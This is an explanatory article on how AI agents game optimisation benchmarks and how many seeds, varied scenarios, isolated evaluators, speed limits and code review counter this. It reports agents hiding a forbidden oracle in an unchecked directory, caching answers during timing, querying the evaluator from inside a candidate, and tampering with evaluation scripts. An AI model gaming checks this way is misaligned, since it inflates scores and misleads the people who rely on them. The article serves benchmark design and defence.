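# Using many seeds and scenarios to stop agents gaming optimisation benchmarks

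## How an agent can fit a fixed test instead of solving the problem

In an optimisation benchmark, an AI agent submits a program, a control policy or a design, and an automatic evaluator runs it and returns a score. There is no answer key. The agent tries to get the highest score it can, usually over many attempts. People then treat the score as a measure of how good the submission is in general, which is justified only if the submission would score about the same on inputs the evaluator did not use.

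An agent's score on a fixed test can greatly overstate how well its solution works. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) set AI agents 134 day-long tasks, one of which was to train a controller that walks a simulated two-legged robot over rough ground. According to Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker* page, the robot earns 300 points or more for reaching the far end of the course and loses 100 points if it falls, and a controller solves the course by scoring 300 within the time limit. The harder version, called Hardcore, adds ladders, stumps and pitfalls. During the task's development, the evaluator ran every submission on the same deterministic episode. One run scored 301.5 on that episode in Hardcore but averaged about 12 over 100 local episodes. The official score counted as solving the course, but the average suggests that the robot usually covered some ground and then fell.

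The designers responded by scoring the task on hidden sets of many seeds. In the public release on Hugging Face, five models current in mid-2026 score between 17.5 and 23.3 on it after 12 hours. These scores are on the benchmark's own scale of 0 to 100, so they can't be compared with the 301.5, but they suggest that the task is far from solved.

### The loop of proposing and scoring

Optimisation benchmarks commonly ask for faster code, heuristics or control policies. One faster-code task in *EdgeBench* is to write a nearest-neighbour search that answers as many queries per second as possible while still finding enough of the right neighbours. Heuristics are for combinatorial problems, such as routing and packing, where nobody can compute the best answer in reasonable time. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 of these problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests,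 a Japanese competition series. In one, the program has two seconds to pick 50 of 1,000 delivery orders on a grid and plan a short route. A control policy, like the robot's, picks an action at every moment based on sensor readings.

An agent works in the same loop whatever it is building. It writes a candidate (the program, policy or design it wants scored), the evaluator runs it, and the agent gets back the score along with any error messages or timings. The agent then writes another candidate, often by editing one of the best so far. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in all four frameworks they studied, and ran each search for 100 rounds. One agent that Imajuku and colleagues built wrote roughly 1,000 programs in its search, so it got feedback from the same test many times. Agents are also good at this kind of work.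 One that Sakana AI entered in a live AtCoder contest finished ahead of all 804 human participants.

The agent also has a written description of the task, so in principle it knows what the benchmark's designers want. But *DeltaEvolve* (2026), which formalises the search, points out that such a description may be partly in ordinary language, in which case the objective is only implicit in the evaluator. If the evaluator always runs the same episode, the agent gets feedback only on that episode.

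### Expected score and measured score

A *scenario* is one setting of the problem, such as a map, an input size, a workload or a set of physical parameters. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in one test run, so that anyone can repeat it. One scenario can have any number of seeds. For the robot, the normal and Hardcore courses are two scenarios, and the seed determines the particular terrain. For the delivery problem, the seed determines where the 1,000 orders are. If a candidate makes random choices of its own, as many solvers do, the seed fixes those too.

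A *test panel* is the set of scenarios and seeds on which the evaluator scores a candidate. The idea is an old one: *ParamILS* (2014), on a tool that tunes the settings of algorithms, already has the tool take a list of pairs, each a problem instance and a random seed. (The word "seed" has a second life in this literature. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, use it for a separate start of the whole search, which is a different thing.)

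Behind any panel stands a distribution D of scenarios and seeds that the benchmark is meant to represent. Sometimes D is explicit. AtCoder told contestants exactly how it generates the delivery orders: every coordinate is a uniform random integer from 0 to 800, with a redraw whenever restaurant and customer are less than 100 apart. More often D is vague, something like "the workloads this scheduler will meet". Either way, the quantity of interest is the *expected score* of a candidate c:

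J(c) = the mean of score(c, scenario, seed) over D

No evaluator can run all of D, so it runs a panel of n pairs and reports the *measured score*:

M(c) = [score(c, scenario₁, seed₁) + … + score(c, scenarioₙ, seedₙ)] / n

If someone writes a candidate before drawing the panel from D, M(c) is a fair estimate of J(c), meaning that it is right on average. The loop breaks this because the agent keeps whichever candidates did well on this particular panel. We can write M(c) = J(c) + d(c), where d(c) is the error due to the choice of panel. An increase in d raises M as much as an equal increase in J, so a search that selects for high M favours both equally. Averaged over possible panels, the top measured score is at least as high as the best J of any candidate, and the J of the candidate that earned it cannot exceed that best, so selection can bias the top score upwards but not downwards.

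With a panel of one, M(c) is score(c, scenario₁, seed₁), and the search maximises that score. J affects the search only to the extent that good general candidates also tend to do well on seed₁. For the robot, d was about 290 points out of 301.5.

An invented example shows how a fixed test can favour the worse policy. Suppose there are 1,000 possible terrains. Policy A walks tolerably on all of them and scores 200 every time. Policy B ignores its sensors and replays a recording of motor commands that happens to cross terrain 7 perfectly, for 300 points, but falls on the other 999, for −100 each. Averaged over all the terrains, A scores 200 and B scores −99.6. If the test uses only terrain 7, B wins by 300 to 200. With nine more terrains in the test, B's average falls to −60 and A's stays at 200. An agent could still fit the larger test by finding ten recordings and a rule for telling the terrains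 apart, but that work grows with the number of terrains tested in a way that learning to walk does not.

### How often this happens

Even an automatic tuner that only adjusts an algorithm's parameters can fit a fixed test. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) demonstrates this with a tuner called SMAC. The experimenters had it tune Saps, a randomised solver for logic puzzles, on a single puzzle, so that only the random seeds differed between tuning and testing. SMAC judged each setting on 1, 10 or 100 fixed seeds, and the experimenters then tested the settings it chose on 1,000 new seeds. With one seed, SMAC improved quickly and got the best tuning score, but the gain did not carry over to the new seeds. With 10 or 100 seeds, it improved more slowly and the results held up better. A version that chose how many seeds to use for each setting was fast and generalised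 best.

An agent can also fit a fixed scenario. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) covers AI-written schedulers for cheap cloud machines that the provider can take away at any time. When the search used a single pattern of machine availability, the resulting schedulers did worse on workloads outside the evaluation set.

A program fitted to a benchmark can also look legitimate. In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) examined AI-evolved replacements for a 45-line program that assigns language models to graphics processors. One 66-line replacement prioritised models partly by size, a rule that had no basis in the stated objective but happened to suit the benchmark's workloads. With many small models under heavy load, it can do worse than the original. Nothing in it is hard-coded, and a reviewer could easily mistake the rule for an insight. Across 30 evolved programs, their tool found 49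 weaknesses, but only 6 involved worse solutions (the most common problem was slow running). Because the tool searches for workloads where the new program does worse, the count shows that such workloads exist, but not whether the expected score fell.

Pelleriti and colleagues provide better evidence on that question. They took programs that had improved on the public cases of AtCoder problems and re-scored them on the private cases. Two of the four frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private cases, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606. The sample is small, with 30 pairs of run and problem, but a swing of that size would reverse most rankings.

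Some panels predict test results well. In one case in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, settings ranked almost identically on the training and test puzzles, with a correlation of 0.99. In another, the correlation was 0.15 because earlier researchers had taken the hard puzzles out of the training set and used them as the test set. More seeds would not have fixed this, since the training puzzles came from the wrong distribution.

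### Search set, selection set and final set

The usual protection is to use three separate panels. Scores on the *search set* guide the agent while it improves its candidates. Scores on the *selection set* are then used to choose among the finished candidates. After that choice, the evaluator uses the *final set* only once, to produce the reported score. The *generalisation gap* is the score on the search set minus the score on fresh draws from the same distribution.

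Real benchmarks follow this only in part. In the full version of *ALE-Bench*, the agent can test against 50 public cases as often as time allows, so these act as a search set. It can request the private evaluation only once, and doing so ends its session, which makes the private cases a proper final set. There are typically hundreds of private cases for short contests and thousands for long ones. The benchmark has no official selection set, but the agent could build one by generating new inputs from seeds it chooses. *EdgeBench* hides its test cases but returns feedback from them after each submission, and its published curves track the best score so far. Its hidden cases therefore seem to serve as both search set and final set.

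### Three reasons a measured score comes out too high

Fitting the panel is one of three reasons, and they need different remedies.

A candidate *fits the panel's particulars* when something in it, such as a recorded walk or a rule that suits five workloads, works because of the scenarios and seeds in the test. It gets the same high score if resubmitted to the same evaluator, but a lower one on new seeds. Varied tests counter this by including too many particulars to exploit or by changing them.

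An agent can also raise its score without fitting the test, by *selecting lucky noise*. An agent playing the dungeon game NetHack in *EdgeBench* removed a fixed random seed from its program after working out that more variable results gave it a better chance of one very good evaluation. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484. Some of that difference may be real improvement between early and late versions, but a benchmark that keeps the best score rewards variance either way. This is known as the winner's curse, where the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate how good the candidate is. Larger panels help because averaging reduces the noise, and using four times as many independent runs halves it. Fresh confirmation also helps. It runs the chosen candidate again on a panel that wasn't used to choose it, so the luck does not carry over. On a fixed panel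 where every run is repeatable, luck and fitting are hard to tell apart, because a lucky score also comes back on every resubmission.

An agent can also cheat by *compromising the evaluator*. In another *EdgeBench* task, an agent discovered that the anti-cheating checks skipped one directory, and moved a forbidden implementation into it. It passed 82 of 84 hidden cases and scored 0.980, against 0.121 for the best submission that followed the intended route. Adding more hidden cases would not help, because this shortcut works on every seed. Preventing it requires integrity checks on every path the agent can write to and a judge that runs where the agent cannot reach it. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) also distinguishes overfitting from loophole exploitation in AI-written systems code. It recommends a broad and diverse test set to prevent overfitting, and several kinds of evaluation signal,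 adversarial tests and limits on how much of the program the agent may rewrite to prevent loophole exploitation. The limits matter because agents that could replace whole files exploited loopholes more often and more subtly.

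## Which shortcuts varied tests can stop

Testing on many seeds and scenarios stops a shortcut only if the shortcut's benefit varies between them. Adding terrains stops a robot controller that replays a recording, but not a program that overwrites its own score, because overwriting the score works on every terrain.

### The break-even share

Suppose a shortcut scores h on a share q of the scenarios and l on the others, while an honest candidate scores s everywhere, with s between l and h. The shortcut averages qh + (1 − q)l, which is more than s only if

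q > (s − l) / (h − l)

Suppose h = 100, l = 5 and s = 60. The right-hand side is then 55/95, so the shortcut has to work on more than about 58% of the scenarios. It averages 52.5 if it works on half of them, which is below s, and 62 if it works on six in ten, which is above s. With a single fixed scenario, q can only be 0 or 1, and the agent can keep trying shortcuts until it finds one that works.

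The condition applies to averages, and a small panel can by chance contain too many scenarios that favour the shortcut. With the same scores, a shortcut that works on 30% of draws will win on about one in five panels of three draws, but on fewer than one in a thousand panels of thirty.

The break-even share also depends on how good the honest candidates are. If the best honest score is 12 instead of 60, the shortcut needs to work on only 7.4% of scenarios. Varied tests therefore protect least on very hard tasks, where honest work scores little more than failure. Scores with no upper limit cause a similar problem. Suppose an honest program runs 20 times faster than the baseline, while a shortcut runs 5,000 times faster when it works and at baseline speed when it doesn't. On a plain average, the shortcut wins if it works on one scenario in 250.

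Some benchmarks give no credit if any output is wrong. This rule makes varied tests more effective against shortcuts that fail by giving wrong answers, because such a shortcut earns nothing if it fails on even one draw in the panel.

### Sorting the shortcuts

| Shortcut | Does its benefit change between draws? | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Yes | New inputs |
| Constants tuned to one instance | Yes | Scenarios that differ in the relevant respect |
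| Dependence on one random seed | Yes | New seeds |
| Reusing a result from an earlier call | Only if the input changes between calls | A new input for each timed call |
| An assumption that holds for everything the input generator makes | Not between seeds | A different generator |
| Reused output memory | No | Keeping the reference answer's memory occupied until the check ends |
| Work hidden from the timer | No | Timing the whole run from outside |
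| Calls into the evaluator | No | Running the evaluator in a separate process |
| Forbidden code in a trusted path | No | Integrity checks on every path the agent can write to |
| Forbidden hardware or libraries | No | Removing access, and inspecting the code |

Varying the inputs can stop agents from reusing saved results if the inputs change during timing. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to speed up numerical routines. When the researchers weakened their protocol by fixing the inputs, one answer scored a speedup of 5,309. It saved its result and returned it whenever the input had the same memory address and a few sampled values matched. On new inputs, its speedup was 20. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), agents computed the answer once during the correctness check and returned the saved copy during timing. A new seed for each evaluation would not stop this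 if the evaluator then timed the same input repeatedly. The *HPCAgent-Bench* evaluator switches between several inputs within the timed repetitions, so an answer saved from the previous call is wrong.

An agent can also exploit the generator that makes the inputs. One of Budanaz and colleagues' tasks involves searching for a match in an array. The agents could read an input generator that always put the only match in the same part of the array, although the task doesn't require this. Twelve final answers searched that part first. They passed on every input the generator could produce, so q was 1, and testing more seeds would not have caught them. The official evaluation rejected all twelve because it used a different generator, which the agents could not read and which added an earlier match to every input.

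### Shortcuts that work on every draw

Many of the documented cases come from benchmarks for GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists the most common shortcuts models have taken on KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 kernel-writing problems. Some submissions call an existing library routine instead of a new kernel, and others include a new kernel but never run it. Some kernels compute nothing and still pass, because the evaluator reads their output from memory that still holds the reference solution's correct answer. Others run in one GPU queue while the evaluator times a different one.

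Changing the seed does not stop shortcuts that work whatever the input values are. For example, a candidate solution can reuse the answer that the reference solution left in memory, which is right for any seed because the reference has just computed it for that seed. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), the evaluator prevents this by keeping the reference output until it has finished checking, so the GPU cannot allocate the same memory to the candidate. Timing errors need their own fixes. Some agents in *SOL-ExecBench* returned placeholder objects that did the calculation only when the evaluator compared them with the right answer, after the clock had stopped.

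A candidate program can also use the evaluator to choose its answer. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) reports an example, found by reading programs that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote for CloudCast, a task that involves planning cheap data transfers between cloud providers. One program searched the running functions for names such as "eval" and "sim", then tried to use those functions to score several plans and keep the best. Varied scenarios don't prevent this, because the program can query the evaluator about whichever scenario it faces.

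The best genuine programs scored about 0.01, while the shortcuts typically scored above 0.015. Since the score is 1/(1 + cost), these scores correspond to costs of about $99 and below $66. Sakarvadia and colleagues responded by discarding every result above 0.015. This crude filter would also discard a real breakthrough and let through a shortcut with a smaller gain.

The *EdgeBench* agent that hid a forbidden implementation in an unchecked directory was meant to synthesise a program for a task called "autolifter". Its implementation relied instead on an oracle, a source of correct answers, and scored 0.980. The best honest score was only 0.121, so a shortcut that scored 0.980 on just one case in eight and zero on the rest would still have won.

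### An exploit missing from every test

A panel can also miss an exploit because none of its scenarios allows it. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* after a fairly careful selection over several seeds.

The candidates were reward functions for a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect reward. Metoyer used small grid worlds where the agent has to find keys and open doors. The standard learning algorithm often fails there with only the task's own reward, so Metoyer searched for an additional reward that would help. Each candidate gives the agent four "needs", which it can satisfy by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or operating a door or box. The agent earns reward when the weighted sum of the squared needs falls. Each need has a weight, an amount of relief per event and a rate at which it grows back,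 so twelve numbers define a candidate.

Metoyer scored 240 candidates, half from CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, and half drawn at random. Metoyer used each candidate to train agents on two tasks, with three seeds per task. The candidate's score was the mean learning area, which is the agent's success rate averaged over training. Metoyer then rescored the top three candidates from each method using ten new seeds per task.

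Fresh seeds reversed the order of the two groups of finalists. All three CMA-ES finalists scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower than before, and all three random-search finalists scored higher. Selecting finalists on lucky scores would explain the falls but not the rises, and Metoyer notes that the change of seeds may also have contributed.

The best CMA-ES candidate on the fresh seeds, which Metoyer calls E, also helped on a task that the search had not used. It reached a mean area of 0.457 over 20 seeds on that task, against 0.004 for agents with only the task's own reward. A hand-designed reward that singled out the events relevant to the task did better, at 0.768. But E had passed by the usual standards of a benchmark, because it did well on fresh seeds and on a new scenario.

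Metoyer then trained new agents with E on one of the original tasks and made one change. An action that had done nothing now reset all four needs to zero without penalty. E counts this as satisfying the needs, so it rewards the agent for taking that action. With 20 seeds in each condition, the mean learning area was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it. The agent solved the task on all 20 seeds without the reset, but on only 4 with it. Agents with only the task's own reward had averaged 0.286 on the same task. Those agents used different seeds, but the comparison suggests that E was worse than no extra reward once the reset was available.

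Metoyer predicted the collapse from E's weights before running the test. Every need starts an episode at 0.5, so a reset at that point earns a reward of 0.5² times the sum of the weights, or about 0.64, which is also the maximum E reward for a whole episode. Agents with the reset averaged 0.637 per episode, nearly the maximum, while mostly failing to solve the task.

Selection over several seeds had not protected against this. None of the 1,560 training runs behind the choice of E included a working reset, so the search could not favour a reward that resisted the exploit, even with a thousand seeds per task. The experiment covers only one reward, one task and one exploit, and Metoyer did not check whether any of the other finalists would have resisted it. Still, the reason for the failure is general, because a search can select only against problems that occur in its tests. Metoyer recommends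 including any exploits the designer can anticipate and choosing tasks that differ in structure, since both search tasks involved a short sequence of picking up a key and opening a door.

### Isolating the evaluator

For shortcuts that work on every draw, the first protection is to keep the agent and its candidate away from the evaluator. *EdgeBench* uses two containers, which are sealed-off software environments. The agent works in one that has no hidden tests in it. When it submits, a server copies its code into a new judge container, runs the tests, returns only the feedback that the task allows and destroys the container. (The feedback itself can still give away hidden answers, which is a problem of secrecy.)

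This keeps the agent out, but the candidate still has to run inside the judge. If the candidate shares a process with the scoring code, it may be able to do what the CloudCast program did. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) therefore runs its timing and accuracy checks in separate processes that the candidate cannot reach. It also measures the whole time an AI system uses the kernel, so work in another queue either counts towards the time or leads to wrong outputs.

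The judge should also give programs access only to the hardware that the task allows. Budanaz and colleagues examined two programs that, in a test of CPU code, loaded a GPU library and ran the calculation on the GPU. A check on device use caught both. Varied inputs would never reveal such a program, because it can be correct and fast on any input.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how much different kinds of isolation help. Their agents trained machine-learning models in a workspace that also held the evaluation script and the test data. When the workspace was unprotected, scripted attacks always succeeded, both at changing the evaluation and at reading the test data during training. Scoring with a clean copy of the evaluator from outside the workspace stopped the tampering but left the test data exposed. Blocking access to the test data protected it but left the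 evaluation open to tampering, so both defences were needed to stop both attacks.

The study also included agents told simply to improve the metric. They tried to change the evaluation in half of the episodes, and none succeeded once the evaluator was locked. Locking it increased the median running time by about 25–31%. Both language models in the study were small and are now old, so the 50% rate is weak evidence about current agents. The finding that each defence covers only its own route comes from the scripted attacks, so it doesn't depend on the model.

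### Checking scores against physical limits

A program that skips the work can appear to run faster than the hardware allows. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100 GPU.

- The arithmetic takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. At the chip's peak rate of about 990 trillion per second, this needs at least 0.138 milliseconds.
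- The chip must read two matrices and write one, at two bytes per number, which is about 96 megabytes. At 3.35 terabytes per second, this needs at least 0.029 milliseconds.

The chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the limit is the larger of the two figures, 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel's measured time is shorter, something is wrong. The estimate assumes perfect use of the chip, so a time very close to the limit is also worth checking. Because measurements are slightly noisy, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) flags only times more than 10% below the limit, which in this example means below about 0.124 milliseconds.

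The limit depends on the problem's size, not its values, so it applies to every seed. It works best on large problems. Dozens of the original KernelBench problems took only microseconds, so the time needed to start a kernel could hide how much work it did. The lab enlarged these problems, aiming for 1 to 15 milliseconds each. One simple operation went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds, so a kernel that does nothing would now be easy to detect.

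A speed limit can't catch cheating that produces only a modest speedup. If honest kernels take 0.5 milliseconds and a dishonest one takes 0.2, neither is faster than the limit. It can also raise false alarms, because it is based on the number of operations in the standard method of multiplying matrices, and some methods need fewer. A result faster than the limit should therefore prompt an inspection. Budanaz and colleagues use limits in this way, alongside an automatic scan for suspicious code such as calls that read the timer. These checks flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions, which is few enough for people to read.

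Some tasks unrelated to speed have similar limits. In a packing problem, for example, the total area of the shapes can't exceed the area of the container. CloudCast's cut-off of 0.015 has no such basis, since it came from looking at which programs had cheated.

### Reading the code

Some shortcuts are easier to see in the code than in the scores. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared held-out tests with a language model that read the submitted program. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems. They held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and let the agents see and edit the rest.

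The held-out tests added very little to what the model found by reading the code. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, which is the expected sign of cheating, but four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three other submissions passed all the tests with heuristics that happened to suit the test cases but did not solve the problem in general. Another heuristic solution tried every possibility for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, assuming that 0 was usually right. If that assumption holds for most test cases, q is high, and held-out cases from the same source will not change that.

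On problems with a clear specification, no program with hard-coded answers passed all the held-out tests, as the break-even condition would predict. The tests also take less compute to run than a language model, so they are still useful as a first filter.

GPT-5, as the reviewing model, raised one false alarm on the clearly specified problems and missed none of the known cases. It made four errors on the nine or so ambiguous problems. The comparison included only 12 confirmed cases, and people mostly checked submissions that some method had already flagged, so all the methods may have missed other cases. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues point out that other researchers have had less success with model reviewers on larger codebases.

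GSO's HackDetector works on larger codebases. GSO is a benchmark in which agents try to make real software run faster. After a submission passes the tests, the detector gives GPT-5 the relevant tests, an expert's solution, the agent's solution and a list of criteria (Shetty and Jain, 2025). It collects several verdicts on whether the agent cheated and takes the majority. It classed about 30% of attempts as cheating. The attempts it flagged that had passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts, so the tests missed more than half of the cheating the detector found. The cases included saving results between calls, fitting the test inputs, interfering with the environment and deleting features to save time. GSO also requires at least 95% of the expert's speedup, which removed many of the remaining cases.

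Shetty and Jain refined the detector by checking hundreds of its positive verdicts by hand. That helps reduce false alarms but can't show how many shortcuts the detector misses.

Code review finds far fewer shortcuts where the tests are already varied and there are fewer opportunities to game them. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had two language models read 453 kernels that still beat the baseline after a hidden test with inputs of different signs and sizes. Both models flagged six. People read those six and judged four to be real shortcuts and two to be legitimate optimisations. Zhang and colleagues then had the kernels rewritten from a prompt that did not reveal the test inputs, and the four shortcuts no longer worked.

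## Randomising inputs to catch programs that are wrong elsewhere

Benchmarks that reward faster code usually check that a candidate program gives the same answers as a slow, trusted reference program, and then time the candidate. A candidate can easily run faster by skipping part of the work, so the timings mean little unless the check catches this. But the check can cover only a few of the possible inputs, and a candidate that is wrong on all the others still passes.

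GPU kernels are a good case to study because several teams have re-examined thousands of kernels that had passed such checks. Most kernels also have a reference version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, so the evaluator can compute the correct output for any new input.

### KernelBench's original check

A KernelBench task consists of a PyTorch program and a function that generates its inputs, which have fixed dimensions and random values. In one task, the candidate always multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix. In *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator drew five random inputs, ran the PyTorch program and the candidate on each, and compared the outputs.

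The outputs don't have to match exactly, because computers round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. The evaluator accepts a value x where the reference gives y if

|x − y| ≤ a + r|y|

Here a is the absolute tolerance and r the relative tolerance. KernelBench originally set both to 0.01.

Ouyang and colleagues chose to use five random inputs after testing 100 AI-written kernels with both 5 and 100 inputs. Of the 69 kernels that ran and returned an output of the right shape, 50 matched the reference every time and 19 failed every time, so the extra inputs changed no verdicts. This suggests that a fault this generator can reveal usually appears on nearly every input it produces, but it is not evidence about inputs the generator never produces.

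### Tasks where a constant passes

Random inputs are useful only if they change the right answer by more than the tolerance. Softmax turns a list of k numbers into k positive numbers that add up to 1, so the mean of its outputs is always 1/k, and a program that returns 1/k without reading its input is correct for every seed. Similarly, relu(x − 2) subtracts 2 from x and replaces negative results with zero. If x comes from a standard normal distribution, about 98% of the outputs are zero, and a program that always returns zero gets those right.

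Both examples come from *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR removed tasks like these before testing models on KernelBench. It looked for tasks whose outputs barely changed between seeds, were nearly uniform along a dimension, or were so small that the tolerance could hide an error. It kept some tasks by also varying the weights, which are the learned numbers inside a neural network. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab says the filters removed 43 of the 250 tasks, while METR's count is 45.

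An agent can get a large speedup on a flawed task without making any mistake. One task averaged the output of a convolution down to a single number at each position, then took the softmax of that number, which is always 1. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows an AI-written kernel that used 1.0 instead and ran 123 times faster than the reference. The simplification is valid for every input, so no correctness test should reject it.

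KernelBench v0.1 repaired most of these tasks instead of deleting them. The lab reordered steps that cancelled each other out and removed multiplications that shrank the outputs to almost zero. Recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next, now take that state as an input and return it, so nothing carries over between calls. Some of the tasks that METR had flagged reflect ordinary uses such as classification, so the lab kept them.

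The new version also has an optional function, rand_mix, which can fill an input from several distributions, including normal, uniform between −1 and 1, heavy-tailed (with more extreme values), and strictly positive. The non-normal distributions can reveal numerical errors that normal inputs miss, but the default is still the normal distribution.

The softmax task still had the problem in 2026. It has 393,216 columns, so a typical output is about 0.0000025, while the absolute tolerance, by then tightened to 0.0001, is about 40 times larger. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, found that a kernel that skipped half the outputs could pass, as could one that stored every value one place too far to the right. On a smaller matrix, the errors of these two kernels rose to 0.00077 and 0.00065, enough to fail. A program that returned only zeros would also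 be within the tolerance on the full-size task. The lab enlarged tasks to make timings more reliable, but this makes a softmax harder to check because more outputs share the same total of 1, so each is smaller.

### What robust-kbench changed

Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in September 2025. Its tasks support several initial states, such as different starting weights, and several input configurations, so a kernel that relies on one set of weights or one input size should fail on the others.

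Lange and colleagues also ran their own kernel-writing agent on 200 of the original KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks they considered exploitable. Because they removed tasks rather than testing the same kernels on more seeds, the drop doesn't show how much extra seeds would help.

Many of the excluded speedups may also have been legitimate. Nearly 90 tasks are excluded, most of them because a language model judged the reference program wasteful. Only about 20 are excluded because their output barely changed with the input. In one task with a reference judged wasteful, the program multiplies by a full matrix in which only the diagonal matters. An AI-written kernel instead scaled each row by one number, as a good engineer would, and ran 51 times faster.

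KernelBench-Verified added hidden input distributions and a stronger baseline at the same time, so it is also hard to tell how much each change contributed to the lower scores. The AI company Turing reports that the best model's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times.

### The chance of missing a fault

Suppose a fault shows up on a share p of the inputs that the generator makes. The probability that n independent draws all miss it is

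(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1% of inputs, five random draws miss it 95% of the time, and 300 draws miss it 5% of the time. For a rare fault that affects a fraction p of inputs, a 95% chance of catching it takes about 3/p draws. Five draws give that chance only if the fault affects at least 45% of inputs.

Estimates of p should account for each draw being a whole array of numbers. In an array of a million numbers, a fault that needs one unusual number has a million chances to appear, but a fault that needs an unusual shape has only one, or none if the shape is fixed.

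Missed faults do more harm when a model is learning from the scores. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write kernels. An incorrect kernel received no reward, and a correct one received 0.3 plus its speedup. If a kernel runs faster because it skips some work and the check misses this, training rewards the model for the fault. They tested kernels on randomised inputs and added strict rules against tricks such as copying the reference. Martínez and Sorensen report that Baronio's team also enlarged the problems and ran each candidate before the reference, so that the candidate could not pick up the reference's answer from memory.

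CUDA-L1, another project that trains models to write kernels, increased the number of random inputs to 1,000 and rechecked suspicious speedups. A thousand draws give a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 0.3% of draws. But if the random inputs can never trigger the fault (p = 0), no number of draws will catch it.

### Faults the generator never reveals

A serious fault can have a p of practically zero. Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, trace one through an AI-written KernelBench solution:

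1. At each position, the program takes the smallest of 16 random values centred on zero, which is nearly always negative.
2. It should add up 64 of these minimums, but a loop stops one step early and it adds up only 32.
3. It applies GELU, a function that returns almost zero for strongly negative numbers.
4. It adds a constant, called a bias.

With the default inputs, the sum is strongly negative whether the program adds 32 numbers or 64, so GELU returns almost zero. The error would exceed the tolerance of 0.01 only if the sum of 32 were above about −2.7. In 400,000 simulated outputs, that sum never exceeded −3.7, and the largest error was 0.0005. Inputs that made the minimums positive would reveal the fault. Lange and colleagues' filters had flagged the same task because its output barely depended on its input, so a test for constant outputs would have given some warning.

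The range of input values may also explain how two empty kernels passed KernelBench's tests. In *RESOLVE*, Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026) found them among 100 kernels they had an AI model write. The two kernels were supposed to compute ELU and hardtanh, which both leave any number between 0 and 1 unchanged. If the test drew only such numbers, a program that returned its input would be right every time. Memory reuse is another possible explanation.

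Input shapes matter because kernels process data in blocks. If a row does not fill its block, the kernel has to pad the empty places. Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total, so the padding should be minus infinity, which adds nothing to the total. Padding with zero adds e⁰, or 1, for each empty place. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the right answer is one third for each, but a kernel that pads with zero gives one quarter. The same kernel is correct on a row of 256 that fills its block exactly.

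In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tested whether more varied inputs would catch this fault and eight others. The study used 15 correct kernels and 9 in which Sarkar had planted errors that language models are known to make, such as leaving out a square root. All nine faulty kernels passed a check at one fixed shape. Sarkar's test mixed ordinary sizes with awkward ones such as 1, 3 and 7, used both 32-bit and 16-bit numbers, and compared the results with a 64-bit reference. With 30 draws per kernel in each number format, it rejected all nine faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones.

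The kernel with the padding fault failed 13 of 30 mixed draws. It failed none of 10 draws with regular shapes and 6 of 10 with boundary shapes. If each mixed draw has a 13/30 chance of exposing the fault, five mixed draws would miss it about 6% of the time, while regular shapes that always fill the block would never expose it.

Sarkar planted the nine faults, so the perfect result shows that varied inputs can catch them but doesn't measure how often such faults occur in AI-written kernels. Sarkar also designed the test knowing which kinds of fault it had to find.

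### Comparing ways to generate inputs

A companion study, Sarkar's *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026), compared seven ways of generating inputs, using 10 faulty kernels and 16 correct ones. Each method was run for eight draws on each kernel. The percentages below count draws, so 64% does not mean that the method missed 36% of the faulty kernels.

| Inputs | Failed draws, faulty kernels | Failed draws, correct kernels |
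|---|---|---|
| Regular shapes (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed shapes | 71% | 0% |
| Mixed shapes, 32-bit numbers only | 74% | 0% |
| Mixed shapes, 16-bit numbers only | 74% | 2% |
| Boundary shapes (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed shapes, with 5% of values replaced by zero, infinity or NaN | 94% | 73% |
| Mixed shapes, with extreme values throughout | 99% | 94% |

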